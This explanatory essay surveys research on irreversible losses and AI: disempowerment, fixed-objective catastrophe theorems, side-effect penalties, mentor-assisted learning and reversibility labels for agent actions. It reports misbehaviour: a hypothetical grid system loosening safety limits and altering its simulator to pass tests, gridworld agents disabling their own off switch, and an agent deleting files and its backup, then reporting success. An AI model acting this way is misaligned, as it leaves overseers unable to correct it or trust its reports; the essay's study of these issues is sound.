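Using one institution to correct another may make matters worse. If people lose their wages, a government could tax AI companies' profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this repairs the economic loss but weakens people's influence over the government, which they would need for any later correction. They call the possible result "effectively irreversible" and think it would be an existential catastrophe.

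Economic figures might give little warning. In the milder version of the scenario, output grows and people may even live better, while a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to track measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how far laws have become too complex for people to follow. They still think people can intervene, though they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. They describe a way people could lose the power to correct, but they leave open where the point of no return would lie, so their argument doesn't show how close anyone is to it.

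Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that disempowerment would run so smoothly, and argues that it could branch or reverse. He says such scenarios include the feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it, as people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. His examples are the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who made AI an issue in their 2023 contract dispute. The United States, China and the European Union also have very different institutions, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

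This is a strong objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable, but a weaker one to the claim that it could become irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues argue that having institutions keep one another in check can backfire, and suggest that a state with automated police and surveillance could prevent a revolt. The machine-breakers are not a reassuring precedent either, since Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and on Kulveit and colleagues' account that need disappears. Resistance therefore seems most likely to succeed early, while people still have something to withhold.

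Jedlička's list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, in which early choices become hard to reverse because of sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate. Britain settled its dispute over the width of railway tracks with an act of Parliament in 1846. Engineers could lay track to another width today, but every train and station would have to change too. A society may take a path because of conflict and chance, and may still find it very hard to leave.

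### What happens if the objective stays fixed

Once people lose the power to revise a system's objective, that objective stays as they left it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine how much a designer would have to get right in advance if an objective could never change. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The designer supplies an imperfect proxy, and a system that knows how the world works chooses the plan that scores highest on that proxy.

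Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot that knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A robot that understands the world very well but pursues an arbitrary goal could rearrange everything to achieve it, which would probably be terrible. They set a threshold between the values of these two outcomes and count any outcome below it as catastrophic.

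Their Theorem 1 sets a minimum of *D*/*p* on the information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must contain to keep expected value at or above the threshold. *D* measures how far the threshold lies above what an arbitrary goal would achieve, and *p* is the highest average probability with which a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome. *D* is divided by *p* because the designer doesn't know which good outcomes will be attainable, and so has to identify enough of them that at least one is likely to be attainable.

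For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal achieves about 0.001, including an allowance for how much its results vary. *D* is then about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits of information about what the designer wants. Each answer about which of two outcomes a person prefers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion answers. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement for something like an advanced coding system would be far higher.

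The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences are related, since someone who objects to one outcome in which everybody dies will object to the other such outcomes too. A second theorem lets the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would help little, because in their example a whole group is no easier to bring about than a single outcome. That step depends on another strong assumption, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. The theorems give good reason to think that a capable system with a fixed objective is dangerous, but exactly how much information it would need remains uncertain.

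A third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and limit on the system's capabilities does better than the harmless robot on the floor, provided that some of the best uninformed plans would turn out better than others. A weak system with a poor objective can therefore be useful even if a much stronger one with the same objective may be catastrophic.

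These theorems make no assumption about whether recovery is possible. An outcome in the model is a whole course of events, so its value already includes any recovery. Catastrophe means low value, whether or not the damage is permanent. The model also has no step in which someone notices a loss and changes the objective, so the theorems do not show that the strategy of correcting after noticing fails. If anything, they show why a principal with a very capable system would need that strategy or a better one, and why losing the power to revise would be so serious. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to do better than a fixed objective, but they leave the question of when it would prevent catastrophe to future work.

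They describe a system that runs software for an electricity grid and whose objective is based on reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. An engineer who noticed this in time could restore the limits and the simulator. After a major blackout, the engineer could still make those repairs and get the power back on, but could not bring back anyone who had died. Marklund and colleagues note that a designer can usually rule out a particular failure after identifying it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

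In one form of updating they propose, the system could ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of before bringing them about. This could prevent even a strictly irreversible loss if the answer comes in time. But it works only if the system recognises that it is unsure, and a system that had counted every avoided shutdown as a success would have had no reason to ask.

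## Whether the kind of loss can be recognised in time

A principal can treat a strictly irreversible loss differently from one that is slow or costly to reverse only if somebody classifies the loss before it happens. Owners who knew that the recommender would drive members away for good could protect the community from the start, but if they found out two years later, they could only decide what to do with the members they still had. Some losses are hard to classify even while people are living through them, as Greaves's secret lock-in shows.

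### Warnings from a glacier

Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica flows off the land and ends in a floating shelf. When warm water melts the shelf from below, the line where the ice starts to float moves inland. This can let more ice flow out to sea, and if new snow does not replace it, the retreat sustains itself. The glacier may have gone through such a retreat in the 1940s, when it came loose from an undersea ridge, and another may be under way. However, *The tipping points and early warning indicators for Pine Island Glacier* (Rosier, Reese and colleagues, 2021) notes that neither models nor observations had firmly established whether a self-sustaining retreat had begun.

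They distinguish four ways a glacier could respond to warmer water. It could shrink in proportion to the warming and grow back when the water cools. It could shrink a lot after a little warming and still grow back. It could grow back only once the water cools well below the temperature that set off the retreat, just as the murky lake clears only at a much lower level of fertiliser. Or it could fail to grow back at any temperature in the range they tested, which they call "permanently irreversible".

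Someone watching the ice disappear could not easily tell the last three apart. Rosier and colleagues therefore say that, without prior knowledge of a system, people generally cannot tell whether it has crossed a tipping point unless they reverse the pressure and see whether it recovers. For a real glacier, this would mean cooling the ocean, and people would learn the result only after the ice was lost.

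Rosier and colleagues ran the test in a computer model. They slowly increased the melting beneath the shelf and found three tipping points. The last, at about 1.2°C of ocean warming from the model's starting state, caused the whole glacier to retreat. Such a retreat could start a collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, which would raise sea levels by more than 3 metres.

It may also be possible to detect an approaching tipping point without reversing anything, because many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they near one. Each measurement then looks more like the one before. In a simple model where disturbances fade over a typical time of *τ* years, the correlation between one yearly measurement and the next is e^(−1/*τ*), which is 0.37 when *τ* is 1 year, 0.90 at 10 years and 0.99 at 100. In the glacier model, recovery slowed before all three retreats.

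This kind of warning is valuable because it can come before the loss, but it requires a long series of measurements and a pressure that builds slowly. In a simplified version of the model, an uneven bed under the ice made the signal harder to detect. The signal also shows only that a threshold is near, not whether crossing it could be reversed. The recommender's owners would have trouble using it at all because they had never regularly measured the community's well-being.

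### Scoring the way back

AI researchers can test reversals easily, because their systems often learn in simulated worlds. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalised a system for making earlier or alternative states harder to reach. The penalty was meant to stop the system from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room, without researchers having to list everything it might damage.

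"Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability" defines the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as the maximum, over all policies, of E[*γ*^*N*]. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y*, E is the average over chance events, and *γ* is a discount factor of at most 1. The table shows the reachability for several ways back to an earlier state.

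| Quickest way back | *γ* = 0.99 | *γ* = 0.999 | *γ* = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 steps | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 10 steps with a 50% chance, otherwise never | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *γ* is 1, the score is the probability of ever getting back, and only a true dead end scores 0. This is the strict view, extended to allow for chance. A lower *γ* gives a version of the time-scale view, and whoever sets it is choosing the period that matters. A return that takes 1,000 steps scores almost 0 when *γ* is 0.99, but more than a third of the full score when *γ* is 0.999.

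The formula assumes the best possible policy, so a loss counts as reversible if a perfectly skilled system could reverse it, even if nobody expects the system to try. Greaves rejected a measure of humanity's potential based on a similar assumption.

The basic formula counts only exact recovery, so Krakovna and colleagues also propose a version with a distance term, *δ*, for how far the state at each step is from the one people want back. The score is the maximum over policies of the sum over *t* of (1 − *γ*)*γ*^*t* E[e^(−*δ*)]. If the system reaches a state at distance *δ* after *N* steps and stays there, and all earlier states were too far from the wanted one to add to the score, the score is *γ*^*N* × e^(−*δ*).

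The market hall had 50 stalls and reopens with 30, so the missing share, *δ*, is 0.4. With *γ* at 0.99, the hall scores 0.67 if it reopens at once and about 0.25 if it takes 100 steps. A full restoration after about 40 steps would also score 0.67, so choosing *γ* and *δ* determines how much delay is as bad as a given shortfall. The designer also has to decide whether *δ* covers the building's history as well as its stalls.

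Neither version of the measure includes the cost of going back. At a *γ* of 0.99, a state one step away gets a high score, 0.99, whether that step costs £10 or £10 billion. The measure can therefore represent strict irreversibility, slow recovery and degraded restoration, but not prohibitive cost. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding a term for cost.

### Sushi, vases and a box

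In a 2018 paper and its revisions, Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms a few squares wide. They trained each system for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

In one room, a box blocked the way to the goal. The quickest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would stay permanently, and a slightly longer route pushed it aside. A penalty based only on whether the system could return to the baseline state failed to prevent the quick route, because both routes received the maximum penalty. After pushing the box aside, the system could push it back, but it would then be standing on the other side of the box, so it could never restore the room exactly. As in the argument from entropy, the problem comes from treating the exact state of everything as the thing lost.

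Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, is the average drop in the reachability of all states compared with a baseline. With two vases there are four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Breaking the first vase makes two of the four states unreachable, for a penalty of a half, while breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of three-quarters. This penalty led the system to push the box aside.

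The penalty still barely increases once the damage is large. If the example is extended to any number of vases, the penalty for breaking *k* of them is 1 − 1/2^*k*, which is already 0.999 for ten. A system that had broken ten vases out of a hundred would add less than 0.001 to its penalty by breaking the other ninety. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states people care about. That would help, but somebody would have to know which states those were.

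The choice of baseline caused other problems. In a room modelled on a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carried a dish to a hungry customer. When the penalty compared the room with its starting state, a system using relative reachability took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would be irreversible. This stopped when the penalty instead compared the room with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. But in another room, where the system earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, some versions with this baseline collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, since it would have broken without them.

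A third baseline, in which the system skips only its latest action, avoided both problems. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that doing nothing is not always a sensible comparison. If a car on a winding road would crash as soon as its driver stopped steering, a penalty based on this baseline would not deter the driver from spilling coffee in the car.

In another test, the system could disable its own off switch. With the baseline of doing nothing throughout, some versions that penalised only decreases in reachability disabled it, probably because a system that stays on can reach more states than one that has been off since the start. Reachability here means what the system can reach, but the strategy of noticing a loss and then correcting it depends on what the principal can reach. A change may therefore remove the principal's most important option even if it leaves all of the system's options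 open.

These experiments showed that a penalty can discourage irreversible changes without a list of them, but also that it can easily encourage something worse. Krakovna and colleagues considered the exact measure impractical beyond gridworlds. Their systems also moved around the room thousands of times to learn which states were reachable, whereas the owners of a real platform get one attempt.

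### Learning which way time runs

A person shown two photographs of a vase, one intact and one in pieces, can usually tell which came first. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) describes a different way to find irreversible changes, by training a neural network to give each state a number that tends to increase as time passes. Two states should get about the same number if a change between them is equally likely in either direction, but the later state should get a higher number if the change usually goes one way.

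The size of the increase then measures how irreversible the change is, and a designer can subtract a multiple of it from the system's reward. The increase from breaking a hundred vases was about a hundred times as large as the increase from breaking one, so the penalty did not level off as the relative reachability penalty does.

The direction of time that the network learns depends on whose actions it observes. If it observed only masters of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, it might learn that bowls start in pieces and end up whole. Rahaman and colleagues therefore trained it on random actions, which are unlikely to mend anything. A broken bowl that only a master could mend counts as nearly irreversible under this approach, but as recoverable under reachability, which assumes the best policy. The random approach is safer if no master is available, but random actions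 may never reach the parts of a complicated world where the worst losses could happen.

The method also works only where some changes run mainly one way. A film of a billiard ball on a frictionless table looks equally plausible backwards, so the network could learn nothing from it. Two states with no route between them can also receive the same number, so a designer who takes a difference of zero as proof that a change is reversible could miss a strictly irreversible loss.

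### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A system could also ask for help whenever it does not recognise its situation, whatever kind of loss may follow. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why some help is necessary. Suppose a system can choose between two untried actions, one of which leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward. It cannot tell from what it knows which is which, and it cannot learn from a mistake because it gets no second attempt.

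Most theories of learning avoid this problem by assuming that a system can recover from any error. In some, the system is periodically reset to its starting state. In others, it is judged only on how well it acts from wherever its mistakes have left it, so a system stuck with low reward for ever counts as a success if no action could improve its situation.

Plaut and colleagues instead provide a mentor, who can show the system what to do at any step. The system first works out what it would do by default, then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the system asks the mentor. Otherwise it usually goes ahead. This relies on local generalisation, the assumption that the harm from applying the mentor's advice for one situation to another is at most a constant times the distance between them.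 For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same risk of cancer as a 3.1 mm spot that is otherwise similar.

The system has to be very careful, because even a small average risk per step can make catastrophe likely over many steps. The earlier model in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the overall chance of avoiding it. A system that is 99.9 per cent safe at every step has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The goal is therefore for the system's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows.

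Plaut and colleagues prove that such a system can do nearly as well as its mentor on average while asking for help less and less often. If it takes *T* steps and needs *n* numbers to describe a situation, the upper limits on its total shortfall and its requests for help both grow roughly as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), so the limit on the share of steps at which it asks falls roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). Ignoring other factors, the limit on this share over a million steps is about 3 per cent when *n* is 1, 53 per cent when *n* is 10 and 93 per cent when *n* is 100. A real situation would usually take far more than ten numbers to describe, so the guarantee allows the system to ask almost all the time.

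They say the method is not ready for practical use. It needs a mentor who is always available and a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and researchers cannot yet reliably detect unfamiliar situations. It also assumes the system can observe everything relevant about its situation. Giving the system records of past decisions before it starts could reduce how often it has to ask the mentor.

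Asking a mentor about unfamiliar situations has an advantage over measuring reversibility, because the system does not have to identify which kind of loss it might cause. But its safety depends on the mentor's judgement. If the mentor has not realised that a ranking change harms the community, the system will learn to make that change. The measure of similarity can also have the same fault as a proxy objective. If it compares situations only by revenue and engagement, the system may treat a platform whose community is falling apart as familiar, and so not ask for help.

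### Labels for what software agents do

For AI agents that send emails, manage files or make payments, people can try to classify each action in advance by how reversible it is. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains that this is needed more for agents than for chatbots, because a user who spots a chatbot's mistake can ignore the answer. An agent may already have changed something outside the conversation, and an irreversible early step can limit every later correction.

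Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file that it can delete.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further step can make the result acceptable. An agent can send a correction after an email, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
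- Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only one at a prohibitive cost. The examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

The last class combines losses that are strictly irreversible with those that are prohibitively costly to reverse. The compensable class includes many actions that can be only partly undone. For example, some recipients of a corrected email will remember the first version better than the correction. Slow recovery has no separate class, so a refund that arrives in a day is classed the same as one that takes a year.

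Zhai and colleagues argue that better planning cannot remove the loss caused by an action once the agent has taken it. If the user changes the instructions and an earlier irreversible action conflicts with the new ones, the agent can no longer satisfy them in full. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it implies that designers should add ways to undo actions, or have agents leave irreversible steps until last. Like ICARDA's duplicate seeds, these measures change what kind of loss a mistake would cause.

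They also tested a method that returns the agent to just before its first conflicting action that it cannot exactly undo. In 1,008 runs, this produced work of statistically indistinguishable quality from starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. But the tools were simulated, and they already had the correct labels, so the experiment doesn't show how to get a good classification.

A label of "reversible" or "irreversible" can easily be wrong because it describes a command, while the harm comes from the command's consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example that restoring an old file on a company's own computer does not retract software the company has already released. Cancelling an agent's action also does not remove data that somebody has already copied. The paper recommends more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair.

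*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action by reversibility and consequence. It classes drafting a memo as "fully reversible" and moving funds as irreversible. A recipient may agree to send the money back, so "irreversible" is best read here as meaning that the sender cannot undo the payment alone. The paper gives creating further agents a separate label, "amplifying", and warns that several agents together may be able to do things that none of them could do separately. A loss caused by a combination of actions may therefore be missed even if each action is labelled correctly.

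### Whether agents act on the difference

A correct label helps only if the agent responds to it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which an instruction began with making an archive copy of one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all without asking for confirmation, including the archive it had just made. This destroyed the backup that would have made the loss of that file reversible, and the model then reported success, which gave the user no reason to look for a problem. One case does not show how common such errors are.

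Some agents take reversibility into account when deciding whether to act. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which more than one record could match a user's request. When the researchers replaced an irreversible action with a reversible one for 13 agents, four became 21 to 44 percentage points more likely to act in one condition, and three became 29 to 38 points more likely in another.

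But acting more freely makes sense only if the user hears about it in time. In a third condition, 12 agents took the reversible action, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. When the action in that condition was irreversible, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, mentioned the other matching record in 63 per cent of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through. If an agent says nothing, the user takes longer to notice, and a customer can correct an order only until the warehouse ships it.

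A separate safeguard can hold back a destructive action. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested one on agents that damage correct work after a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake. This gate blocked destructive actions until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed a second time. Across two models, the over-correction rate fell from about 42 to 12 per cent. False confessions fell less, from about 38 to 22 per cent, so the gate often prevented the damage even when the agent had accepted the accusation. The gate still has to recognise which actions are destructive, and a user who is confidently wrong can still approve the action by confirming again.

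### The wording of rules for AI

Rules for AI developers also distinguish harms by whether anyone could repair them, but they define the boundary differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, sets criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely. One criterion is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", where irremediable means that no feasible measures could put it right.

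This plainly covers strictly irreversible losses, and probably prohibitively costly ones, depending on how much expense still counts as feasible. It does not clearly cover a harm that feasible measures would take fifty years to repair, or one they would repair only in part. The word "instantaneous" covers a different problem, harm that arrives all at once, so that noticing it cannot limit the damage even if people can repair everything afterwards.

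The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. It lists being difficult or impossible to reverse among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, and describes this as lasting change that takes extraordinary effort, resources or time to remedy, or that is permanent. The wording covers losses that are strictly irreversible, prohibitively costly to reverse or slow to reverse, as well as some that are worth repairing at great expense. It does not explicitly mention losses that can be restored only in a degraded form, though a regulator could treat whatever stays missing as a permanent change.

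Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude AI models asks Claude to consider how reversible a harm would be, and to give weight to how much worse an unrecoverable situation is than a bad but recoverable one. "Unrecoverable" is closer to Ord's concern than to the strict view. Strictly irreversible losses clearly make a harm less reversible, but Claude has to judge how much cost, delay or incomplete recovery should count.

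The constitution also advises special caution about potentially destructive actions, because the moment before one is usually when pausing for a person to confirm is most worthwhile. The water company has the same reason for waiting, but here the pause is on a scale of minutes instead of a year.
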